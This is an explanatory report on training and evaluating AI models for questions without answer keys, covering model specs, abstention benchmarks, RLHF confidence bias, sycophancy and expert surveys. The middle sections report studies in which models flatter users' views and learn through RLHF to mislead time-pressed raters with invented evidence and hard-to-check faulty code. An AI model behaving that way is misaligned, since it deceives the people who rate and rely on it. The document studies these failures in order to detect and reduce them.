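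Anthropic also wants Claude to handle moral uncertainty and disagreement well. In *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an 'Ongoing Inquiry'*, rickmossart writes that the company asks Claude to aim for calibrated uncertainty across ethical theories instead of adopting one fixed framework, and would like firmer guidance. "Calibrated" also can't have its technical meaning here, since there is no answer key. In practice the instruction has to mean something like "don't be surer than the arguments justify", and a rater has to judge how much confidence they justify.

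OpenAI published the latest edition of the Model Spec, which sets out its rules, on 29 October 2026 with a post, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the five values that now organise the document is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), the model may take a side when a user asks it to but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

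On the question about distant generations, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose". That rules out building a discount rate into advice without saying so, but it allows explaining what different rates imply. An August revision, described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), had already clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises, which matters for loaded questions such as "Why was war inevitable even without Sarajevo?"

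In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) told the model to answer moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, by presenting laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. The model was still to state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. Where there were several perspectives, it was to give the strongest arguments for each and more attention to those with wider acceptance and stronger evidence, which is the third form in the table. If a user insisted that it pick a side, one approved reply was to flip an imaginary coin and announce "YES". That would be a worse answer to the Sarajevo question than declining, because a reader could mistake the coin toss for a judgement.

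The rules also differ in rank. Mowshowitz's outline in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists objectivity as a user-level rule and "Express uncertainty" as only a guideline. A user has to override a user-level rule explicitly, while context alone can override a guideline. So a message like "quick answer, I'm in a meeting" might lead an AI to answer "yes" instead of "probably, though it's close".

Both companies concede that training doesn't fully achieve what they describe. OpenAI wrote in October that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always match the constitution.

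### Worked case: is the model itself conscious?

Users often ask chatbots whether they are conscious, meaning whether they have experiences. The question may be uncheckable, because a model trained on human writing could describe an inner life whether or not it had one. As with the dispute about time, there may be a hidden fact, or people may only be disagreeing about words. There may also be no fact at all, because a language model is so unlike the animals for which people developed the word "conscious".

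ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* quotes Anthropic on whether Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for its own sake. The company is wary of overstating the likelihood that it is, but doesn't want to "dismiss it out of hand". It adds that some questions about AI sentience "may never be fully resolved" if there is a "hard problem of consciousness", roughly the problem of explaining why any physical process comes with experience.

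OpenAI changed its position on what its models should say about their own consciousness. An earlier revision of its Model Spec, described in *James Diacoumis's Shortform*, encouraged the model to express uncertainty instead of categorically denying that it is conscious. Diacoumis welcomed this because it is neither obviously true nor obviously false that an AI is or could become conscious, and because training a conscious AI always to deny its experience would be a serious ethical matter. He also thinks telling the truth is probably important for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

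Both companies have therefore ruled out a flat "no", but "I'm uncertain" still gives little information. It fits a credence of 0.02 as well as one of 0.6, and these would have different implications for how people should treat the system. Part of the question is also easier to answer. Joanne Jang of OpenAI, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI leaves the question of AI consciousness consciously unanswered*, separates "ontological" consciousness, whether a model is fundamentally conscious, from perceived consciousness, how conscious it seems to people. Researchers can measure perceived consciousness with a survey.

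A better answer would make that distinction and then explain what follows from different theories of consciousness. If consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, a current language model or a successor might be conscious. If it requires a living body, no language model is conscious. The answer should also warn that a model's statements about its own consciousness, including "I don't know whether I'm conscious," are weak evidence, because its developer decided what it should say on the subject and trained it to say that.

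### Tests in which "I don't know" is the right answer

Researchers have built several tests of whether models recognise questions they can't answer. For an early one, described in *Knowledge of Knowledge* (2023), crowd workers wrote questions without definitive answers, such as "Are there other forms of intelligent life in the universe?" The researchers added similar questions that do have answers, which make up about half of the resulting Known-Unknown Questions dataset, and labelled each unknown question with the reason for the uncertainty. According to the survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), the dataset covers unresolved problems, future events, false assumptions, ambiguous wording and counterfactuals.

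The SelfAware dataset, from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023), has 1,032 unanswerable questions and 2,337 answerable ones. The researchers kept an unanswerable question only if all three analysts agreed it had no answer. The unanswerable questions include questions without scientific consensus, questions about imagined futures and questions of pure taste.

Including answerable questions in a test stops a model from scoring well by always declining. A model that declined every question in SelfAware would handle all 1,032 unanswerable questions correctly but fail the 2,337 answerable ones, which make up 69% of the test.

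*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets covering unknown answers, missing information, false premises, subjective questions and outdated information. A model abstained if it declined to give a definitive answer. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Fine-tuning for reasoning, which trains a model to work through a problem at length before answering, made abstention 24% worse on average. Abstention declined even in mathematics and science, the subjects on which developers train reasoning models most directly.

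The models in this study date from 2025 or before, so the figures may not hold for current ones. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models had internal information about whether a problem was solvable but still failed to abstain from unsolvable ones. This suggests the problem arose more because models weren't in the habit of abstaining than because they lacked knowledge, which fits the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues described.

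These tests are useful for questions where any specific answer would be a fabrication, such as which year the next financial crisis will begin, but they fit the three running examples badly. A model that replies "nobody can know" to the Sarajevo question earns full marks. So does one that explains the alliances, estimates the effect of Russia's growth and then adds that no archive could settle the matter. A reply of "about 55%, for these reasons" may lose marks if the judge counts a probability as a definite answer. Training on these scores would not favor the second reply over the first, and it might discourage the third.

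### What models say when asked for their philosophy

Models will state philosophical views if prompted the right way. In an informal test in January 2025, five models answered questions from the 2020 PhilPapers survey, a questionnaire for professional philosophers. Four of them, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the B-theory of time, which says that no moment is objectively the present. GPT-4o chose the A-theory, which says that there is an objective present. All five chose moral realism, physicalism about the mind, and compatibilism, the view that free will is possible even if earlier events determine every choice.

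The answers were sometimes inconsistent. GPT-4o picked virtue ethics, which judges actions mainly by the character they express. It then said it would push someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley and save more lives, because this minimised harm.

The test covered only five models, all now several generations old, so it provides little evidence about today's systems. Its method is still a useful warning. The prompt asked how each model would answer "if you had opinions", which invites it to play a character who has some. The same model might decline if a user asked what it thought. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, "I don't have any opinions on that" was an approved reply to a question about affirmative action. The test therefore measured the views a model produces when the prompt sets aside its usual reticence, which may differ from what users ordinarily hear.

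Forcing a model to choose also hides how strongly it holds its view. Models with credences of 0.51 and 0.99 in the B-theory would both answer "B-theory". Evaluators should ask the question as a user would if they want to know what users will hear. To measure how strongly a model leans, they should ask for its credences, offer "there is no fact of the matter" as an option, and repeat the question in several wordings.

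### Should a model keep its views to itself?

The main argument for reticence is scale. A philosophy teacher who overrates eternalism influences a few hundred students, while a popular chatbot gives its opinion to far more people. Anthropic warns in the constitution that Claude could affect society far more than an individual by nudging people toward its views. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that forming opinions is central to human autonomy and that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) likewise favours AI that many people can understand and help shape over AI controlled by a few.

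A society could lose accuracy if everyone takes their opinions from one AI model. If 101 advisers each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. That falls to 60% if they all repeat the opinion of one model that is right 60% of the time. Real advisers read the same books, so their mistakes are never fully independent, but sharing a chatbot makes them even less so. If the question can't be checked, nobody will find out later that they were all wrong.

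The opposing argument is that balance can mislead as much as an opinion can. An even-handed discussion of whether the universe is five minutes old would leave a trusting reader less informed than before. OpenAI accepted this for easy cases in its 2025 rules. It called refusing to discuss a controversial subject "itself a form of agenda" and told the model not to respond with false neutrality where there was no valid opposing view. Its approved answer to whether tall people should be allowed to play sports was "Yes, of course they should!"

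Because hardly anyone disputes that case, it gives little guidance on the others. Mowshowitz similarly complains that the answers to the new examples in the 2026 edition are so overdetermined that they don't teach a model what to do when the decision is difficult.

An AI system that withholds its opinion still influences readers through its choice of which views to mention, even though defenders of reticence want to avoid that influence. For example, an answer about time that mentions eternalism and presentism, but not the view that there is no fact of the matter, steers readers away from that third view. Readers can notice and dispute a stated opinion more easily than an omission.

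The scale argument is strongest for questions of value, because the answer legitimately depends in part on the reader's own values, which the model can't supply. It is weaker for the Sarajevo question. If a model has weighed the evidence on how likely war was, withholding its estimate doesn't help a reader who wants to know, as long as the answer would also show how the estimate changes under other assumptions. The question about time falls in between, and a model can reasonably give a view on it if it also gives the strongest objection.

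OpenAI's current rule is that the model should take a side when asked, but it can be unclear whether a user is asking for that. Someone who types "Are past, present and future equally real?" may want the model's verdict or an overview. Whoever writes the target has to decide which reading is the default, because otherwise each rater will choose their own.

### A sample rubric

A rubric lets raters apply these decisions. The one below has six criteria, each worth up to two points. Here are two answers to the Sarajevo question to grade with it.

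Answer A: "Some historians believe the alliance system made war inevitable, while others see the assassination as a tragic accident without which peace might have lasted. Both sides make strong points, and we can never know what would have happened."

Answer B: "Probably, but it's close, and no archive can settle it. If Princip had fired and missed, I'd put the chance of a war involving Germany, Austria-Hungary, Russia and France by the end of 1920 at about 55%. The alliances and Germany's war plan would have remained, but four serious crises since 1905 had passed without such a war. I'd lower the estimate to 30% if you think Russia's growing strength would have made Germany cautious, or raise it to 70% if you think it would have tempted Germany to strike early."

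| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the question specific enough to answer | 0: "war" and the archduke's survival stay vague | 2: defines both |
| Gets the checkable facts right | 1: no errors, but almost nothing to check | 2: the alliances, war plan and crises are all correct |
| Presents the serious rival views and their support | 1: two views, no indication of support | 1: two views of Russia's growth, no indication of who holds them |
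| Commits itself as far as the question allows | 0: no estimate | 2: a chance, with a statement of what can't be known |
| Gives reasons that justify its confidence | 0: "strong points" without saying what they are | 1: does not justify the exact figure |
| Lets readers substitute their own assumptions | 0 | 2: gives a figure for each view of Russia |
| Total out of 12 | 2 | 10 |

Answer B loses a point on the fifth criterion because it never explains why the second view of Russia deserves a credence of more than half. Its estimate of 55%, a weighted average of 30% and 70%, implies a credence of 0.625 in that view. A rater can notice this omission without knowing what would have happened in 1914.

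The fourth criterion needs different instructions for other kinds of question. An answer about the distant future could earn both points by explaining what several discount rates imply and where the reader has to choose.

A model could also learn to game the rubric by adding a percentage and two "if you think" sentences to every answer. To discourage this, the developer can include questions where that pattern is wrong. For example, a model asked whether the universe began five minutes ago should give a plain "no", and an answer of 30% or 70% depending on the reader's assumptions should score badly.

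## What human ratings reward when nobody can check the answer

A rubric changes a model only if raters apply it and training passes their choices on to the model. In ordinary RLHF, many raters have no detailed rubric and just pick the better of two answers. Their picks affect how the model writes about 1914 only after two more steps, which can turn a mild preference for one style into a strong habit.

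### From one rater's choice to a changed model

The reward model gives each answer a single number, its score r. To turn scores into predictions about raters, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Each answer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance. If A scores 1 point more, it wins 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points more, it wins 88% of the time. The difference is the log-odds of A winning, which is the natural logarithm of the odds.

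To train the reward model, developers show it many pairs of answers and penalise it by −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if it scored the chosen answer 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scored it 1 point lower, in which case training adjusts the scores more strongly. The data record which answer won but not why, so the model learns to reward whatever features winning answers tend to share.

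Here is an invented example. Suppose confident wording adds 0.8 to an answer's score and visible correctness adds 2.0.

| Comparison | Difference in score | Chance that the first answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable question: correct but hedged, against wrong but confident | 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2 | 77% |
| Checkable question: correct and confident, against correct but hedged | 0.8 | 69% |
| Uncheckable question: confident, against hedged | 0.8 | 69% |

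These imaginary raters like confidence as much in arithmetic as in counterfactual history. In arithmetic, correctness usually outweighs it. On the Sarajevo question they can't see which answer is correct, so only the wording affects their ratings. The second row shows that making questions checkable doesn't remove the pressure towards confidence. But raters who can see errors could also learn to punish confident errors more than hedged ones, which would counteract that pressure.

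In the last step, reinforcement learning, developers usually penalise the main model for drifting away from its original behaviour. If the penalty has strength β, the best possible result multiplies the original odds between two answers by e^(difference in score ÷ β). For example, if the model at first writes the confident and the hedged answer equally often, and their scores differ by 0.8, the odds become e^(0.8 ÷ β) to 1 in favour of the higher-scoring answer.

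| Penalty strength β | Share of confident answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 83% |
| 0.2 | 98% |
| 0.1 | More than 99.9% |

At β = 0.2, if raters choose the confident version 69% of the time, the trained model writes it 98% of the time. Real training stops short of this theoretical result, but it still moves the model toward the confident version.

### Evidence of a bias towards confidence

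Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether confident wording hides mistakes. They used hidden instructions to make language models write either cautiously or with authority. Crowdworkers marked errors in the texts, and a separate group rated overall quality. The experiment covered 1,500 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with 7,200 annotations. To estimate the true errors, the researchers also marked 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

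Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They thought the cautious answers contained more errors than ordinary answers, but the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

More assertive answers also tended to get higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that raters may reward assertiveness, or good answers may happen to be more assertive. The error counts are better evidence because they compare the crowdworkers with more careful readers of the same answers.

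An earlier experiment in the same paper showed that raters struggle to judge one quality at a time. The researchers paired some answers with the wrong request. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although changing the request doesn't make a statement false. Refusing to answer lowered overall ratings more than any other fault, and factual errors lowered them much less. Training a model on these ratings would teach it to avoid saying "nobody can know", but would only weakly reward it for getting the alliances right.

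Raters may dislike doubt more than they like certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared plain statements with versions containing "strengtheners", such as "I'm certain", or "weakeners", such as "I'm not sure". A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86. Human raters' choices also showed a bias against weakeners, but no preference for strengtheners. If the reward model's scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a plain statement would be preferred to a hedged one more than 99% of the time.

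So training on ratings will probably lead a model to write "War would have come" rather than "War would certainly have come". An evaluator would do better to count how many of the model's hedges have disappeared, because counting words like "certainly" would miss the change.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect more cleanly by adding random confidence scores, either between 0 and 3 or between 7 and 10, to identical answers. The reward models they tested consistently scored the high-confidence copy above the low-confidence one, even when raters had originally rejected the answer. The researchers also asked models to state their confidence on a multiple-choice test before and after RLHF. The models' stated confidence varied widely before RLHF but was mostly high afterwards.

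These were small models that are now old. Michael and colleagues found overconfidence in more recent models too, but their results don't show how much of it came from ratings and how much from right-or-wrong grading. Developers can correct some of the overconfidence where answer keys exist. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that small models trained on mathematics problems were overconfident under some reward formulas and well calibrated under others.

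### Agreement and persuasion

Raters also reward answers that agree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in all five AI assistants tested. In a set of human preference data, matching the user's existing views was one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. The researchers also wrote replies to users who held common misconceptions and scored the replies with the reward model for Claude 2. A well-written reply that endorsed the misconception scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with a good explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time.

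An explanation could show that each misconception in that test was false. But suppose a user writes, "My grandfather always said the Kaiser would have found another excuse. Was he right?" Nobody can check, so raters can't penalize an answer for wrongly agreeing with the grandfather or reward one for correctly disagreeing. Agreement could therefore influence the rating more here than it did in the experiment.

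Measuring sycophancy depends partly on judgement. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) classified how 14 models replied to users who disagreed with them. Two AI judges each matched about 82% of 320 human labels. They agreed almost perfectly with the human labels on whether a reply contained an apology, scoring 0.94 and 0.99 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They scored only 0.52 and 0.40 on what happened to the disputed claim, which matters most for sycophancy, and the human annotators also agreed least with each other on this. A developer who trained against these labels might end up with a model that apologises less but gives way just as often.

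Training on ratings can also make a model better at persuading raters without making it more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. After RLHF, the models convinced more people but were no better at solving the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that were hard to check.

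Training rewarded the models for winning approval, though nobody had told them to mislead anyone, and the raters had too little time to find every error. Even on the Sarajevo question, a rater with enough time could discover that a quotation from the German chancellor was fake.

### Vagueness can win too

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2025) edited answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, and compared each with its original. Across these features, reward models and similar AI judges picked the edited version more than 60% of the time, and their choices differed from people's in about 40% of cases.

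This is compatible with the evidence on hedges, because being vague is different from being uncertain. "I'd put the chance of a general war by the end of 1920 at 55%" expresses doubt about a specific claim, whereas "The alliance system profoundly shaped Europe's path" expresses no doubt but is so vague that hardly any history would conflict with it. A reward model could both penalise hedges and reward vagueness, and training would then favour confident but vague statements. This is a guess about how the two biases would combine, but developers should look for it, because a check for overconfident predictions would miss such answers.

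### Should plausibility be the training target?

When nobody can check an answer, raters can reward only how plausible it seems. The writer Wei Dai has argued that this is a bad target for philosophy. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, he compares the problem with that of image generators, which at the time drew hands with six fingers but have since become much better. Developers could collect more photographs of hands, and they got quick feedback because anyone can recognise a badly drawn one. Good philosophical writing is scarce, nobody has a good explicit account of what makes it good, and bad work is hard to recognise.

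A commenter on the same post replied that people would notice if an AI was bad at philosophy and wouldn't give it any power, just as they wouldn't employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. But mathematicians can check a proof. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study overlooked factual errors in assertive summaries and how-to guides, which are much easier to judge than arguments about whether the future is real.

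Dai also points out that people who start out confused about philosophy can find any of several incompatible systems highly plausible, depending on which they meet first. Analytic, continental and non-Western traditions have all convinced intelligent people. A model trained to sound plausible could therefore settle on any of them. He would prefer to train the AI without aiming directly at plausibility, have independent grounds for thinking it competent, and use plausibility only to catch errors.

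The reply to this is that every available method optimises for plausibility at some point. A model that imitates human philosophers learns from arguments that people found plausible enough to write down. A developer who trains a model on cases where people are confident, hoping the skill will carry over to other cases, relies on what people find plausible in the first group. Consistency checks also rely on plausibility. Even a person thinking alone keeps the ideas that seem good to her, though she can at least judge arguments about as well as she can produce them.

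How often the developer relies on plausibility matters, even though the reply is right that nobody can avoid it altogether. If she trains a model by other means and then has philosophers read 50 of its answers, an absurd answer is a useful warning, because the model wasn't trained to satisfy those readers. If she instead uses their approval as the reward for a million answers, the model has many chances to learn what impresses them. It also learns this, more slowly, if she keeps retraining it until it passes their review.

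But Dai's plan has a large gap, because it needs an independent reason to trust the model. Ideally, he would first work out what philosophy is and how philosophical reasoning succeeds. Nobody has done that, so developers who can't wait will have to use ratings and limit the damage they do.

### How far experts agree

One way to improve ratings is to use better raters. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how far this helps with work that is hard to check. They recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

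Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues had them discuss the proposals in pairs and then kept only the judgements made with strong confidence. Either change alone produced less agreement, 59% with the confidence filter and 49% with discussion. Researchers' judgements were compared only with those from the other pair, so the improvement can't have come from one partner persuading the other. But the 68% figure rests on only 65 comparisons.

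The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals, chosen so that the researcher supplying the answer was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with 77% of these answers. A stricter method, which counts only pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83% agreement but covers only 50 of the pairs. Both figures are for unusually clear cases.

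We can estimate the researchers' accuracy from these percentages if we assume that one proposal in each pair is better and that each researcher picks it with probability a, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², so 53% agreement implies that each is right about 62% of the time, and 68% agreement implies 80%.

That argument depends heavily on the assumption of independence. In the invented example above, raters who could see only the wording chose the confident answer 69% of the time. Two such raters would agree 57% of the time (0.69² + 0.31²), more often than the safety researchers did before discussion. A developer who selects raters for agreement may therefore be selecting people who share a bias.

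AI judges did worse than the researchers on TASTE. The best, Claude Fable 5, picked the expert's choice 60% of the time, and the others' scores were within the range that guessing could produce. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its original prompt, despite instructions not to focus on that. The comparison somewhat favours the people, who had discussed the proposals when the models hadn't.

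The models near chance included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents, according to Baig and colleagues. Doing well on those tests therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can predict these experts' preferences. But with only 92 pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

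*InsightPro* (2026) gives a more favourable picture. Three experts scored 72 research ideas on six qualities. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with one another, and GPT-6 Astra's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with theirs. The ideas came from six systems, so differences in quality may have been easier to see than in TASTE, where one system wrote everything. But soundness, which is most of what a rater should grade on an uncheckable question, was the hardest quality for the experts and every AI judge to agree on. It was also the only quality on which Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other.

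Experts don't need to agree when a task produces a measurable result. *TasteVal* (2026), for instance, has at least two experts attempt each research task and uses the best human attempt as the standard for AI systems. The Sarajevo question has no measurable result, so no attempt can be singled out as the best.

### Finding the failure in the data

Each of these failures leaves a different trace, which a developer can look for before and after training.

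| Failure | Test of the raters or reward model | Sign in the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias towards confidence | Score the same answer with and without its hedges | Hedges disappear, but the evidence in the answers stays the same |
| Sycophancy | Score the same answer after users have stated opposite opinions | The chance of war goes up for users who think it was inevitable and down for those who don't |
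| Persuasion without accuracy | Mix in checkable questions whose answers the raters don't know | Approval rises on those questions and accuracy doesn't |
| Reward for vagueness | Remove the dates, countries and estimates from an answer and score it again | Answers lose detail until the same paragraph would fit several questions |
| Noisy ratings | Give the same pairs to a second group of raters | Training on a different half of the ratings gives a noticeably different model |
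| Order bias | Swap the two answers | Usually none if the order was random, because the errors mostly cancel out |

The first test should include questions with strong, moderate and weak evidence. A reward model should score "no" above "probably not" when the question is whether the universe began five minutes ago, so a preference for the confident answer shows bias only if it persists when the evidence is weak.

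The third test is indirect because it measures persuasion on questions with known answers, and the model may behave differently on questions without them. The test can reveal a problem, but a good result doesn't guarantee that the answers about 1914 are honest.

### Remedies

The most direct way to remove a bias towards confidence is to train the reward model on pairs of answers that differ only in confidence. Leng and colleagues took each pair in a preference dataset and made high-confidence and low-confidence versions of both the chosen and the rejected answer. They trained the reward model to score the high-confidence version higher for chosen answers and the low-confidence version higher for rejected ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, this cut Llama 3 8B's expected calibration error (ECE) by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points compared with ordinary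 RLHF.

They also tried a method that leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training:

reward = score without confidence + 2 × (score without confidence − running average) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

If an answer scores 1 point above the running average, stating 90% confidence adds a bonus of 0.8. If it scores 1 point below, the same confidence incurs a penalty of 0.8. This formula also reduced calibration error. But the bonus grows linearly with confidence, so whenever an answer's expected score is above average, stating 100% confidence gives the highest expected bonus. Scoring forecasts by their absolute distance from the outcome has the same defect.

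Both methods use raters' approval as a substitute for correctness. That is reasonable in school mathematics, where the better-liked answer is often the correct one. For the Sarajevo question, they would teach a model to be confident whenever it writes an essay that raters enjoy. Developers can use matched pairs more safely by labeling them as ties. The reward model's penalty is then lowest when it gives both versions the same score, which removes the 0.8 bonus from the invented example. Tie labels don't teach the model how confident to be, so the developer needs another source for that.

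Matched pairs can reduce other biases too. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs that contrasted features such as vagueness. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of it remained.

Another remedy is to have raters grade an answer's reasons and ignore its verdict. A rater can check whether Germany had promised to support Austria-Hungary, whether the argument allows for the four earlier crises, and whether the 55% figure follows from the assumptions. To test whether raters ignore the verdict, a developer can give them two answers with equally good reasons and opposite verdicts. Over many such pairs, each verdict should win about half the time.

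The evidence for this remedy is mixed. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, AI judges matched human labels better on the evidence in a reply (0.67 and 0.73) than on the outcome for the disputed claim (0.40 and 0.52). But seeing that an answer gives evidence is easier than judging whether the evidence is good, and the experts in *InsightPro* agreed least on soundness.

Rubrics break the judgement into smaller parts. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) compared AI judges with and without a rubric on attempts to reproduce machine-learning research. When the two judges disagreed about a pair of attempts, people sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time. This is only weak support for the rubric, because a result at least that lopsided would occur about 11% of the time if people had no preference between the judges. Most models did better on TASTE with the researchers'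 rubric than with no guidance, but they still overvalued the original prompt despite the rubric's instruction not to.

Training the raters should help too. Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, several examples and knowledgeable annotators, but warn that some ambiguity will remain. There is better evidence for discussion between raters, from TASTE, but that study needed about 90 hours of expert time to get 92 usable pairs from 45 prompts. For every five prompts, four researchers each spent 90 minutes rating and 60 minutes in discussion. Ordinary preference datasets contain tens of thousands of pairs, so a developer could use this method for a test set or a small set of examples, but probably not for a whole training run.

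Debate uses a second AI to help the rater. Two models argue for different answers and point out each other's mistakes, which can expose false claims that a busy rater would miss, and a judge picks the winner. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this on reading-comprehension questions. The debaters could see the whole text, while the judges could see only quotations from it that a program had verified. Debate raised accuracy from 60% to 88% for human judges and from 48% to 76% for AI judges. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, the reverse of what Wen and colleagues found when a single model addressed the rater.

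In those debates, one answer was correct and the text contained the evidence for it. In a debate about Sarajevo, an opponent could still expose an invented quotation or a forgotten crisis. But two honest debaters could agree on every document and still disagree about what Russia's growing strength would have led Germany to do, and the judge might then pick the better speaker. Swapping the debaters' sides would reveal this. If the same model wins whichever side it argues, the verdicts reflect its debating skill, and the developer should discard them but keep the factual corrections.

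## Using expert opinion in place of an answer key

Ordinary raters can't tell which answer about 1914 is right, so a developer might turn to specialists and treat their views as the answer key. Expert opinion is the simplest proxy, a measurable substitute for the missing true answer.

A developer can score a model against a survey of experts by counting the majority view as correct. The model then gets its best Brier score by giving that view a probability of 1, even if the experts split 51 to 49. The developer can instead draw one expert at random each time and score the model against that expert's view. If 62% of experts accept moral realism, the model then does best by reporting 0.62. With random draws, the model therefore learns what share of experts hold each view, which it can't learn from majority labels.

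### What philosophers answered in 2020

For philosophy, the obvious source is the 2020 PhilPapers survey. Its organisers, including David Bourget and David Chalmers, invited 7,685 philosophers, who either were regular faculty in six English-speaking countries or worked elsewhere and published in English. The 1,785 (23%) who completed the survey answered 40 main questions and at least ten of another 60. They could accept a view, lean toward it, combine several, write in their own, or say that they didn't know the issue well enough.

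| Question | Share who accept or lean toward each view |
|---|---|
| Is there an objective present? | No (B-theory) 38%, yes (A-theory) 27%, other 36% |
| Which times are real? | All (eternalism) 40%, only the present (presentism) 18%, past and present but not future (growing block) 17%, other 25% |
| Free will | Compatible with determinism 59%, real and incompatible with it 19%, does not exist 11%, other 11% |
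| Morality | Realism 62%, anti-realism 26%, other 12% |

These percentages leave out people who skipped a question or felt too unfamiliar with it to answer. If we count all 1,785 respondents, support for the B-theory falls from 38% to 24%. Both figures are correct, but a developer who chooses one for training also chooses whether to count "I don't know enough" as an expert opinion.

The order of the questions can also affect the answers. Among people who gave a definite answer to the trolley problem, 89% would divert the trolley in one order and 78% in the other, depending on whether they had already read the case of pushing a man off a footbridge. The organisers tested every pair of questions and found that effects this strong were rare.

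They also declined to present the results as a guide to philosophical truth, because it isn't clear that philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

### Why a share is not a credence

Suppose 60 of 100 experts each give a view a credence of 0.55, and the other 40 each give it 0.05. Then 60% of the panel favours the view, but the average credence is only 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.35. A survey that records only which side each expert takes would give the same result if the 60 were nearly certain.

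Even the average credence may not be the right one to adopt. If each expert independently has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and we start with even odds, each "yes" multiplies the odds of yes by 1.5 and each "no" divides them by 1.5. If 60 experts say yes and 40 say no, the odds become 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. But if all 100 took their opinions from a few teachers, the same split would justify far less confidence. A 60% share can therefore support a credence near 0.6 or near 1, depending on how the experts formed their opinions.

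The share of experts who hold a view can also overstate how likely it is to be true. In the survey, 5% of respondents accepted or leaned toward scepticism about the external world. That may suggest that the sceptical arguments are hard to answer, but it need not lead anyone to assign a 5% probability to the hypothesis that there are no tables.

### Do specialists know better?

On belief in God, the majority answer depends on whether the panel is limited to specialists. Among respondents who gave one of the listed answers, 78% of philosophers of religion favoured theism, compared with 17% of other philosophers.

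Specialists may believe in God because they understand the arguments better, or believers may be more likely to specialise in them. In *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, De Cruz (2018) asked philosophers of religion about their careers and beliefs. Of the 139 whose answers she analysed, 43.9% named their religious upbringing, identity or experience as a reason for entering the field, and only 7.2% mentioned a wish to defend or spread their views. Seventeen (12.2%) had moved from belief to nonbelief or agnosticism, often as undergraduates, while thirteen (9.4%) had moved the other way.

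If studying the arguments produced most of the specialists' theism, we would expect far more of them to have gained belief than lost it. Self-selection is therefore the better explanation for most of the gap. The evidence is limited because De Cruz recruited volunteers through a mailing list and blogs, and people who lost their faith may have left the field before she could ask them. Self-selection makes the number of theists among specialists weak evidence for theism, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

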